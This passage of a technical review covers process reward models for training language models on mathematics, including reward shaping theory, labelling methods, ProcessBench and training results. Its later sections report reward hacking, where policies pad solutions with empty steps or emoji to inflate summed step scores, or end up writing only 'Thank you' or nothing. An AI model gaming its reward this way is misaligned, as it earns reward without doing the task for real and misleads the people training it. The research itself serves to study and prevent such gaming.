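$$A^\mu(s, a) = Q^\mu(s, a) - V^\mu(s)$$

Jia and colleagues prove that these advantages can serve as the entire reward, with no separate outcome reward. The proof uses a known identity, the performance difference lemma. If J is a policy's expected outcome reward, then for any policy π

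$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^\mu(s_h, a_h)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the expected total reward of π when the reward for each step is its advantage under μ. The left-hand side is the accuracy of π minus a constant, so this reward ranks all policies in the same order as accuracy does.

This is potential-based shaping in another form. If the potentials in the table are the true chances of success under μ, the column of totals lists the advantages, with the outcome reward included. The result holds for any μ. For example, if μ fails from every unfinished state, the advantages are zero until the last step, where they equal the outcome reward.

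A reward model that predicts advantages directly loses some of this protection. Errors in separately predicted advantages can add up over a solution, whereas errors in a potential cancel because each potential is added once and subtracted once. Jia and colleagues' bound on the resulting loss grows with the number of steps, the size of the errors, and how poorly the training data covers the states that other policies visit.

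They also prove that the chance of success Q^μ is unsafe as a reward by itself. In some tasks, the policy that maximizes it scores at least 1/3 lower than the best policy, out of a maximum of 1. To see how this can happen, suppose a model can either derive an answer or look it up in a source that is right 60% of the time. The policy μ always looks it up and would fail at the derivation, while a better policy could derive the answer every time.

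With Q^μ as the reward, choosing the lookup earns 0.6 and carrying it out earns another 0.6 on average, for a total of 1.2. Choosing the derivation earns 0 and completing it correctly earns 1, so training favors the lookup. With advantages, the lookup earns 0 on average and the derivation earns −0.6 + 1 = 0.4, which is the difference in accuracy between them.

### Measuring progress with a separate prover

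Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, had already built a training method on advantages. They keep the outcome reward and add the advantage of each step under a second policy μ, which they call the prover. In the update, the credit for step a in state s is

$$Q^\pi(s, a) + \alpha A^\mu(s, a)$$

where π is the policy in training and α sets the weight of the prover's advantages.

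If π were its own prover, the credit would become (1 + α)Q^π − αV^π. Since V^π is the same for every step available in a given state, the update would favor the same steps as an outcome reward does. A very weak prover has advantages close to zero, because it fails after good and bad steps alike. A very strong prover can still solve the problem after the policy merely restates the question, so the useless step doesn't lower the prover's chance of success. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a strong prover's chance of success instead of its advantage, the policies learned to do nothing but rephrase the question.

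A useful prover succeeds after some of the policy's steps and fails after others. The policy itself can serve as the prover if it gets K attempts from each point and counts as successful when any attempt is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. With K = 4, a step that raises the policy's own chance from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the prover's from about 0.19 to 0.34, an increase about three times as large. But if a step raises the policy's chance from 0.3 to 0.5, a prover with K = 32 is almost certain to succeed both before and after the step, so its success rate barely reflects the improvement.

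Setlur and colleagues first tested the method on a toy task in which the policy had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens, with advantages calculated exactly. With a suitable prover, the policy reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations, while training on the outcome reward alone was ineffective. The policy started at a strength of 5, and only provers with a strength between 8 and 15 helped.

They then trained versions of Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using a reward model to predict the prover's advantages. Accuracy was more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and the policies learned about six times as fast. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked better for both models, even though each policy soon overtook it. The speedup applies only to the reinforcement learning. Training the reward model required extra rollouts from many intermediate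 points, so the total compute saving is smaller.

The guarantee for advantages does not fully cover this method. If each step received credit for its own advantage under the prover and for all later ones, the sum would cancel as before, and the average update would match that from a larger outcome reward. Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own advantage, so the prover can improve the policy's training but can also misdirect it.

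In the lookup example, with μ as the prover, α = 1, and a policy that has already mastered the derivation, choosing the derivation gets a credit of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and choosing the lookup gets 0.6. The update therefore pushes the policy towards the worse method. Setlur and colleagues' theorem reflects this danger, since its lower bound on the improvement from an update rises when the prover distinguishes more sharply between steps and falls when the prover and the policy disagree about which steps are good.

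Progress in this sense also differs from correctness. Setlur and colleagues argue that a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to find an answer, and that step rewards should serve accuracy. A jump to a memorized answer counts as progress because it raises the chance of success. Every reward that leaves an outcome goal unchanged has the same limit. It can make learning more efficient, but a lucky or memorized answer still earns as much in total as a sound derivation, so a developer who wants sound reasoning for its own sake has to change the goal.

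### Does gating preserve the best policies?

Gating changes the goal cautiously, by paying the thinking reward only when the final answer is correct. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, use the formula

$$r = v\,(1 - a + a\,s)$$

Here v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, s is the thinking score mapped to the range from 0 to 1, and a is the weight of that score, set to 0.2. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, however good its reasoning looks, and a correct one gets between 0.8 and 1.

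The paper states a theorem that this reward has the same set of optimal policies as the outcome reward. The proof, in an appendix, defines the potential of a partial trace as its thinking score if the final answer is correct and as zero otherwise. The bonuses then telescope. Because the score of the bare prompt is zero, they sum to the thinking score of the finished response, which is the bonus in the formula.

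But Grześ showed that this remainder must be zero for the guarantee to apply, and if it were zero, the thinking reward would vanish. The potential also depends on whether the final answer will be correct, which the text written so far does not determine. The formal proof repeats the argument of Ng and colleagues without requiring the potential to be zero at the end, so it does not establish the theorem for the reward Zhang and colleagues use.

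The theorem fails even in the most favorable case, where a policy can always write the correct solution with the highest thinking score. Suppose two policies are always right, one with s = 0.3 and the other with s = 0.9. Both are optimal under the outcome reward, but the gated reward gives them 0.86 and 0.98, so the first is no longer optimal. A policy that is optimal under the gated reward must always write a correct solution with the highest score, because wrong answers earn nothing and lower-scoring correct solutions earn less. It is therefore also optimal under the outcome reward.

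Real policies are rarely certain of success, and then the ranking can reverse. A policy that is right 90% of the time with s = 0.2 on its correct answers earns

$$0.9 \times (0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2) = 0.756$$

while one that is right 85% of the time with s = 0.9 earns

$$0.85 \times (0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9) = 0.833$$

If these were the only two policies available, the outcome reward would favor the first and the gated reward the second.

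The weight a limits how much accuracy can be lost by maximizing the gated reward. A policy with accuracy p earns between (1 − a)p and p, so the policy with the highest gated reward must have at least 1 − a times the best available accuracy. If a = 0.2 and the best available accuracy is 90%, that policy is right at least 72% of the time.

That limit applies to the expected reward, which is not exactly what GRPO maximizes. In a group where every answer is correct, the gated rewards differ only by the weight a times the differences in s. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels a, so a weight of 0.01 gives the same advantages as a weight of 0.2. A small weight therefore protects accuracy in groups that mix right and wrong answers, but not in groups where every answer is correct.

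Zhang and colleagues also argue that the gate keeps the thinking reward aligned with accuracy, because only correct solutions earn it. But the gate doesn't guarantee this, since the thinking reward favors the less accurate policy in the reversal above. In their experiments, policies trained with the thinking reward were still more accurate than those trained with a verifier alone, though the theorem doesn't imply that result.

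### Whether the score measures good reasoning

A reward for reasoning can also be valid in the ordinary sense that it measures what it is supposed to measure. This is independent of validity in reward shaping, which means leaving the ranking of policies unchanged. A potential made of random numbers measures nothing, but it leaves the ranking unchanged as long as finished solutions have a potential of zero. Adding a bonus at the end from a perfect judge of soundness changes the ranking, even though the bonus measures soundness correctly.

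Zhang and colleagues report that their thinking score picked the preferred trace in 88.6% of 1,497 test pairs. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 had labelled the preferred trace in the training and test pairs in the same way, so the figure shows how well a smaller model learned to imitate a larger one. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a PRM for mathematics, agreed with the test labels only 46.3% of the time, slightly below chance. The PRM may still be good at finding errors, because the labels also reward concise and well-organized traces, and every trace in the pairs had reached the right answer.

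Whether the reversal from 0.756 to 0.833 is acceptable depends on this kind of validity. If scores of 0.2 and 0.9 separate lucky answers from sound derivations, a developer may gladly give up five percentage points of accuracy for the better reasoning. The loss of accuracy brings no benefit if the scores only separate plain prose from polished prose. The algebra is the same in both cases, so a developer can tell them apart only by comparing the scores with reasoning whose errors are already known.

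## How models that score individual steps are built

A process reward model (PRM) learns from examples to score individual steps. People can label the steps in those examples, or a program can estimate the labels by finishing each partial solution many times. Some newer methods learn from final outcomes, without step labels. The methods differ in cost and in what their scores measure.

Researchers often compare PRMs on ProcessBench, a set of written solutions to mathematics problems. For each solution, the PRM has to identify the first wrong step or report that every step is correct. The problems range from the school word problems of the GSM8K collection to olympiad questions. If a PRM is right about a share a of the solutions that contain an error and a share b of those that do not, its F1 score is

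$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A PRM that never reports an error has a = 0, so its F1 is 0 even though b is 1. Papers usually give the score out of 100.

### Labels written by people

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared step labels with outcome labels on GSM8K. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that a correct solution would have to undo. The researchers labelled every step before the marked one correct and the rest incorrect. After removing ambiguous problems and the work of annotators who often disagreed with others, they had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

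The process reward model (PRM) learned to output "correct" or "incorrect" after each step. An outcome-supervised model learned the same format, but every step in its training data had the label of the final answer. A policy with 70 billion parameters wrote 96 solutions per problem, and each reward model helped choose among them. The chosen answer was wrong on 14.1% of problems with the PRM and 14.8% with the outcome-supervised model. Among solutions with right answers, 3.5% contained a wrong step with the PRM and 4.4% with the outcome-supervised model, compared with 11.4% when a majority vote picked the answer. The raters disagreed so often about wrong steps that the difference between 3.5% and 4.4% means little.

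The outcome-supervised model had learned something close to step checking. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. Policies trained against the two reward models also performed similarly, with wrong steps in 3.8% of right answers for the PRM and 3.4% for the outcome-supervised model.

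Lightman and colleagues collected far more labels, on harder problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH. The labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for doubtful cases such as a valid but unhelpful suggestion. They saw the right final answer but no reference solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards one method. To join the main phase, which produced about 95% of the data, a labeler had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. In that phase, labelers stopped at the first negative step in each solution.

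The researchers repeatedly retrained the PRM and sent labelers the wrong-answer solutions that it scored highest, since it must have overrated at least one step in each. In a simulation, this made labels about 2.6 times as useful as choosing solutions at random. It also meant that only 13% of the solutions in the main phase reached the right answer, although 74% of the labeled steps were correct.

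The smaller experiment mentioned earlier avoided the effects of this selection. It trained all the reward models on the same solutions, up to 200 per problem. Human labeling would have been too expensive, so the large PRM supplied the labels. One reward model was trained on step labels up to the first error. Another was trained on a single label per solution, which was positive only if the large PRM accepted every step. A third was trained on labels from a check of the final answer.

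Each reward model then chose the best of 500 solutions per problem. The models trained on step labels chose best at every training set size. Giving each solution a single label from the large PRM worked better than labeling it by its final answer, probably because the PRM marked solutions as wrong when they reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Like the main experiment, this one tested how well reward models choose among solutions, not how well they work for training a language model.

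Even the large PRM missed some errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. A solution that the PRM failed to flag counts five favorable cases out of 30, one for each color, and gets 1/6. But Bob's bag holds two balls of the color that Alice moved, so there are ten favorable cases and the correct answer is 1/3.

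A limitation of the labels themselves is that they stop at the first error, so a PRM learns little about solutions that recover. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, address this by predicting two probabilities for each step. The break probability α is the chance that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and the repair probability β is the chance that it resolves an earlier error. The probability that the reasoning is valid after step t is then

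$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

If the reasoning is certainly valid before a mistake with α = 0.9, the probability that it is valid falls to 0.1. If the next step corrects the mistake, with α = 0 and β = 0.8, the probability rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. With β fixed at zero, it would stay at 0.1. Gan and colleagues trained their scorer on a fifth of PRM800K together with solutions that had only outcome labels. Fixing β at zero lowered the scorer's F1 on ProcessBench slightly, from 65.8 to 64.5, which is unsurprising because ProcessBench only tests whether a scorer finds the first error. The accuracy of policies trained with the scores fell more, from 65.4% to 63.2%.

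### Labels from repeated continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human labels with labels calculated from a solution split into steps and the right final answer. A second language model, called the completer, finishes the solution several times from the end of each step, and a program checks the answers. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Its hard label is 1 if at least one of them does and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step on about 440,000 solutions, and trained their PRM on the hard labels because these suited an ordinary language-model training setup.

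Suppose a partial solution to the marble problem ends with the false line "4 × 13 = 53", and the completer finishes it eight times. In six continuations, it recalculates the product, gets 52 and ends with the right answer, 45. In the other two, it subtracts 7 from 53 and ends with 46. The soft label is 6/8 = 0.75 and the hard label is 1, although the step is wrong.

The label therefore measures the chance that this completer recovers, not whether the step is correct. A stronger completer would recover more often and give the same false line a higher label. A correct first step can also get a label of 0 if the problem is so hard that all eight continuations fail. Eight attempts also give only a rough estimate, since 6 successes out of 8 are compatible with a true chance from 35% to 97% (a 95% confidence interval).

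More continuations can make hard labels less accurate. If the completer recovers from a false step 10% of the time, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds, so that the step is wrongly labelled correct, is 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand and found that hard labels agreed with theirs on 86% of the steps with four continuations, but less often with more. Soft labels were closer to the human labels when more continuations were used. Still, PRMs trained on the two kinds of label were about equally good at selecting answers.

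Choosing among 256 solutions per problem from LLaMA2-70B, the Math-Shepherd PRM picked a right answer for 44.5% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome-supervised model. It also did better than a PRM trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which was four times as large and came from models similar to the generator. Used as a reward in PPO, the PRM's scores raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while an outcome-supervised model raised it to 31.3%.

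PRMs trained on human labels are better at finding errors. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reports ProcessBench results for two PRMs built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The one trained on PRM800K's human labels has an F1 of 56.5, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels has 28.9. On the hardest group of problems, the scores are 44.3 and 7.7. The datasets differ in more than the source of the labels, but the gap makes sense, because a PRM that learns to give full marks to recoverable mistakes can still pick good answers while missing the errors that ProcessBench tests for.

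### Implicit rewards from outcome labels

Labelling steps with repeated continuations becomes impractical when the PRM has to be updated throughout reinforcement learning. A fixed PRM is more vulnerable to reward hacking as the policy changes, but by one estimate, relabelling every step of every new rollout would require about ten times as many rollouts.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, a paper from 2024, proposed a way to get step scores from a model trained only on outcomes. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) also found that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training brought no further improvement. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, turned the idea into a reinforcement learning method called PRIME. The scorer is a language model that starts as a copy of a fixed reference model. Its reward for a token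 y_t, given the prompt and the text before it, is

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

The numerator is the token's probability under the scorer, the denominator is its probability under the reference model, and β is a positive constant that sets the scale. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.20, the logarithm of the ratio is about 0.41 when the scorer gives it 0.30 and about −0.69 when the scorer gives it 0.10. The score for a step is the sum of its tokens' scores.

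Training uses only the sum over the whole response. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts this sum into a predicted probability that the final answer is right, and training moves that probability towards 1 for right answers and towards 0 for wrong ones. The scorer therefore learns to give text typical of successful responses a higher probability than the reference model does.

In PRIME, the policy, the scorer and the reference model all begin as the same model, so every token reward is zero at first. In each iteration, the policy writes several responses to each prompt and a verifier checks the answers. PRIME drops prompts that are too easy or too hard. It uses the verifier's results as outcome rewards for the policy and as new labels for the scorer. From both the scorer's rewards and the outcome reward, PRIME subtracts baselines taken from the other responses to the same prompt. A token's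 advantage is then the sum of the scorer's adjusted rewards from that token to the end of the response, plus the adjusted outcome reward.

A fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 41.0% over seven mathematics and programming benchmarks after 240 training steps with PRIME, compared with 36.9% after the same number of steps with outcome rewards alone. PRIME has to run and update an additional model at every step, so it reduces compute by less than it reduces the number of steps.

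The weakness of implicit rewards is that training determines only their total over a whole solution. Suppose a wrong solution has two steps and a total score of −3, which corresponds to a 5% chance of success. The training loss is the same whether the first step gets −3 and the second gets 0, or the other way round, but at most one of these assignments locates the error. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, therefore describe the credit for single steps as "weakly identified". Training on many solutions with steps in common will narrow down the possibilities, but a scorer can still fit the totals by penalizing wording or formatting that merely tends to accompany failure.

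Gao and colleagues instead train the score at every point in the solution. Each partial solution gets the final outcome as its label, so the scorer learns how likely the policy is to succeed from there without sampling extra continuations. A step's reward is the change in the underlying score. With a Qwen3-0.6B base model, this raised F1 on ProcessBench from 25.4 to 39.1. With the larger Qwen3-8B, F1 rose only from 42.2 to 45.6, so some of the problem may disappear in larger models.

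### Scorers that reason before judging

Most of the PRMs described so far output only a score. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) treats generative PRMs, which write out their judgment, as a separate class. Developers trained earlier generative PRMs on explanations written by much larger models, and filtered those explanations using human labels or repeated continuations.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* shows that a model can learn to score steps from outcome labels alone. Its method, TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), trains the solution-judging model described earlier and rewards it only for predicting the outcome correctly. After writing its analysis, the model also labels each paragraph of the solution 1 (correct) or 0 (wrong). These labels do not affect the reward, but GRPO applies the resulting advantage to the whole text, including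 the labels.

One solution in the paper states that 0 raised to a huge power is 1 because any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1. An analysis that identifies the swapped base and exponent is likely to end with the correct prediction that the answer is wrong, so training makes such analyses more common.

TIPS raised the F1 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2 using 3,200 outcome-labelled traces. A PRM 18 times as large, trained on labels from continuations and from a stronger model, scores 78.3. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, TIPS raised F1 from 63.8 to 77.7. An implicit PRM built on that model reached only 26.7 with the same number of labelled traces, and 41.5 with 197,000. Outcome labels can evidently support good step judgments if the model can already check a solution, and the starting score of 63.8 indicates that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had much of that ability before training.

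The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to output the labels without written reasoning. This version started at 47.5 and gained 0.7 points, while the version with reasoning gained 13.9. The method clearly needed written reasoning, possibly because it helped the model check the steps. Reasoning also made the model's attempts more varied, which could explain this too, since attempts without it were nearly identical and gave GRPO little to compare. As a control, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the same model to solve problems. Its F1 barely changed, at 62.8, so the gain from TIPS did not come simply from better mathematics.

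Two annotators with doctoral-level training examined 60 judgments by the Instruct version. The model located the first error correctly in 47, but explained the error accurately in only 38 of those. In the other nine, it reached the right answer with bad reasoning, as policies trained on outcomes do.

TIPS can also fail altogether. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, predictions of the outcome kept improving while F1 on ProcessBench peaked early and then fell. The paper suggests that the model had learned to predict failure without properly checking the steps. On tasks where an agent uses tools, TIPS improved detection of the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, probably because an agent can fail by omitting something, without taking any clearly wrong step. Each judgment also takes about 1,800 tokens, which would add up over the hundreds of rollouts in a training step. The paper reports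 no policy trained on the scores.

### Correctness, chance of success and progress

The methods differ most clearly in how they treat a solution in which a later step corrects an earlier mistake. The table uses the earlier four-step example, in which the chance of success starts at 0.5.

| Step | Is the step correct? | Are all steps so far correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
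| 1. Sets up the problem | Yes | Yes | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 2. Makes a slip | No | No | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 3. Finds and corrects the slip | Yes | No | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| 4. Gives the right answer | Yes | No | 1.0 | +0.2 |

Uesato and colleagues label steps according to the question in the third column, so the correction in step 3 counts as incorrect. Labels in TIPS are meant to be closer to the second column, since a later paragraph counts as wrong only if it is faulty itself or relies on an earlier mistake. Math-Shepherd's soft labels estimate its own completer's chance of success. PRIME's rewards measure a form of progress, because they add up to a predicted chance of success on a logarithmic scale.

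A mistake can be easier to see from progress than from the chance of success. If all eight continuations succeed before the line "4 × 13 = 53" and six succeed after it, the soft label is still 0.75, but progress is −0.25. But a correct step that merely restates the problem makes no progress, so someone checking a student's work needs to know about correctness instead. For training a policy to reach right answers, progress has the advantage that rewarding it leaves that goal unchanged, under the conditions explained earlier.

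### What ProcessBench leaves out

ProcessBench's F1 score depends only on where a PRM places the first error. The scores of later steps have no effect, and neither does how far a score is above or below the threshold. A PRM that estimates the chance of success perfectly can fail this test. It would give the false line in the marble problem 0.75, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would report no error.

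The solutions in ProcessBench are also fixed, whereas a policy in training keeps changing in response to the PRM's scores.

Results for other uses suggest that these omissions matter. TIPS raised the F1 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking by almost 25 points, but when the model chose among eight solutions per problem, average accuracy rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%. Perfect selection would have reached 78.1%, the share of problems for which at least one of the eight solutions was right. Gao and colleagues found a direct conflict between the two uses. When they trained their smallest scorer, giving more weight to the early parts of solutions produced the best F1 on ProcessBench (40.1) but the worst selection accuracy on MATH problems (43.1%), while giving more weight to the late parts produced the worst F1 (37.2) and the best accuracy (46.5%).

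Gan and colleagues compared their scorer's F1 on ProcessBench with the accuracy of the policy it was used to train. During training, they used its scores only for prompts where every rollout was wrong. A version trained only on step labels had a higher F1 than one trained only on outcome labels (58.3 against 56.2) but produced a less accurate policy (59.8% against 61.6%). Of the seven versions they tested, the full method had the highest F1 and produced the best policy. Among the four versions with the next-highest F1, the one with the lowest F1 produced the best policy. Differences of a point or two may be noise, but these results give a developer little reason to use F1 to choose between two decent PRMs for training.

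## What happens when step scores are used in training

The simplest way to train on a PRM's scores is to add them to the outcome reward. This often fails because a policy can earn more reward by writing more steps. Later methods cap the scores, rate a solution by its worst step, or compare wrong solutions only with one another. Several of them have produced better policies than outcome rewards alone, but how much better depends on which settings the compared training runs shared.

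### Padding for points

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early and detailed account of the failure in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 5 points, and a process reward model (PRM) added a score between 0 and 1 for every step. As in Math-Shepherd, the PRM had learned from step labels produced by sampling several continuations from each step.

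Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems under greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next token). Training with outcome rewards alone raised accuracy to 30.6%. With the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data and declined further in later passes.

One solution illustrates the cause. The problem asks for the tenth term of 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35 and so on. The policy wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which the PRM scored above 0.9, but did none of the work they describe. It then added steps of a single word or an emoji. The PRM gave these only 0.1 to 0.2, but any positive score adds to the total. The solution's total was 146 points, almost 30 times the reward for a right answer.

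To confirm the explanation, Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions with nonsense such as "Step done", or with copies of a middle step. The padded versions ranked far above the originals by summed score. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step did not solve the problem. Dividing the scores by the number of steps also failed when a solution repeated its last sentence often enough.

Adding a reward model trained on outcomes didn't improve accuracy, which was 30.57% with it and 30.58% without it. This makes sense because the verifier already provides the exact result that such a model tries to predict.

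### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each step's score r_k and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

Suppose a solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, which add up to 1.9. Adding three padding steps at 0.9 would raise the sum to 4.6. Clip prevents this by subtracting a threshold from each score and capping the result at 0. With an illustrative threshold of 0.5, the clipped scores are 0, 0 and −0.4, and the same padding leaves their sum at −0.4. The policy can then increase its reward only by avoiding bad steps. Because an extra step can lower the sum but never raise it, Clip slightly favors short solutions.

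Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's own. For a solution of K steps,

$$r_k^{\Delta} = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

The rewards from step k to the end then add up to r_k, because all the later scores cancel. Padding no longer increases the credit of earlier steps.

The cancellation resembles potential-based shaping, but under Delta each step still receives credit for its own score. Suppose the policy has found the right answer and can either state it or write one more easy step first. Stating it earns a credit of 5, while the easy step earns 5 plus its own score, so the update still favors the extra step. Clipping the scores first removes that preference, because the easy step's clipped score is at most zero.

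Training with Delta alone was stable and reached an accuracy of 30.7%. Delta and Clip together reached 31.4%, compared with 30.6% for outcome rewards alone. Gao and colleagues also tested the combination on six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Compared with outcome rewards alone, it changed greedy accuracy on MATH by −0.4 to +0.9 points and raised accuracy with random sampling by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The results include no measure of variation between training runs. Clip and Delta clearly prevent the collapse, but there is only weak evidence that the repaired scores improve accuracy much over outcome rewards alone.

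### Why some developers gave up on step scores

*DeepSeek-R1* lists PRMs among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
- A trained PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra compute and complicates the whole process.

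DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but judged their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning to be small compared with the computation they added. In a related attempt, DeepSeek guided a tree search with a model that estimates the chance of success from a partial solution. It trained this model and the policy on the results, but found it hard to improve the two together.

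DeepSeek gives no figures for these attempts and says they do not show that the methods cannot work. Its account is still useful because it describes training on a far larger scale than most published experiments with PRMs.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider range of failures in much smaller models (0.6 to 3 billion parameters). One of its two datasets contains puzzles about restaurant prices. A typical clue gives the difference in price between two crab cakes and two burritos, and the model must chain such clues to find the price of another dish. In half of the puzzles, a necessary clue is missing, so the right answer is "Unknown". The other dataset asks whether a conclusion follows from a set of logical rules.

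The researchers tried many ways of rewarding the steps. They divided the reasoning by sentences, line breaks or explicit tags. They scored the steps with a language model, a program that matched intermediate values, or measures of the policy's uncertainty. In some runs, the reasoning received only the step scores and the answer received only the outcome reward, while in others the reasoning received a mixture of both. None of these designs gave a useful learning signal for any of the three models on either dataset.

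The matching program's failure is the most informative because a trained judge's mistakes cannot explain it. Exact checks of this kind did help in the experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue. One likely reason for the different results is how much each policy could already do. On the price puzzles, GRPO with outcome rewards taught all three models to answer "Unknown" every time, which is right for half of the puzzles. Adding one correct worked solution to each group of rollouts raised accuracy from 50% to between 61% and 99%, depending on the model. These models apparently needed examples of good reasoning more than scores for their own reasoning. Liu and colleagues report no figures for the failed designs, so some of them may have helped slightly.

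### Crediting a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that the main problem is the practice of adding up the scores. When developers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they commonly judge each solution by its lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, does the same in training. If w is the position of the lowest score in a solution of n steps, the credit for step t is

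$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Under PURE, the worst step and every step before it get the lowest score as their credit, and later steps get none. With scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the first step's credit is 0.1, and adding three padding steps doesn't change it.

Training software normally adds rewards, so PURE changes the scores before the addition. It multiplies each one by a weight that is largest for the lowest score:

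$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

With T = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used, the weights in the example are about 0.0003, 0.0003 and 0.9993. The new scores add up to about 0.10, very close to the minimum.

A training rollout shows how summing the step scores differs from PURE. The policy wrote three steps of planning and then six steps of solution that contained errors. Summing the scores made the planning more probable and the faulty solution steps less probable. A policy that keeps receiving such updates learns to describe a plan and stop. PURE made all nine steps less probable and lowered the probability of the first wrong step the most.

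Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, OpenAI's collection of human step labels, and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. One version of PURE used only the PRM, and another added a verifier's outcome reward on a random tenth of the problems. The table compares the average accuracy (%) of both versions over five benchmarks with that of training on the verifier's reward alone for all problems.

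| Model | Before training | Verifier only | PRM only | PRM, with verifier on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

The runs with a process reward model (PRM) took about 30% as many training steps as the verifier runs to reach the same accuracy. When Cheng and colleagues summed the step scores in the usual way, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B had fallen to about 30, below its starting point of 39.5.

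Most of the five-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems from an American school competition. Accuracy there was 82.5% with the mixed reward and 60% with the verifier, a difference of nine problems. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was only 0.6 points. The other two models gained more than three points on those four benchmarks, so the mixed reward's advantage does not depend on AMC 2023 alone.

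The averages also come from the best saved version of each policy, which favors methods whose performance rises and then falls. The PRM relied indirectly on correct answers, because its human labelers had seen them. PRM800K covers nearly all the problems in MATH, so it almost certainly includes most of the problems used in training.

### How policies still exploited the PRM

PURE delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it when the PRM was the only reward. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the PRM's reward kept rising after training step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used only the PRM. The policies ended up writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all.

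Their explanation is that the PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a pleasant opening line gets the same score whether or not a solution follows. Taking the minimum of the step scores makes this worse, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. A single harmless line may therefore score higher than a full solution with one doubtful step.

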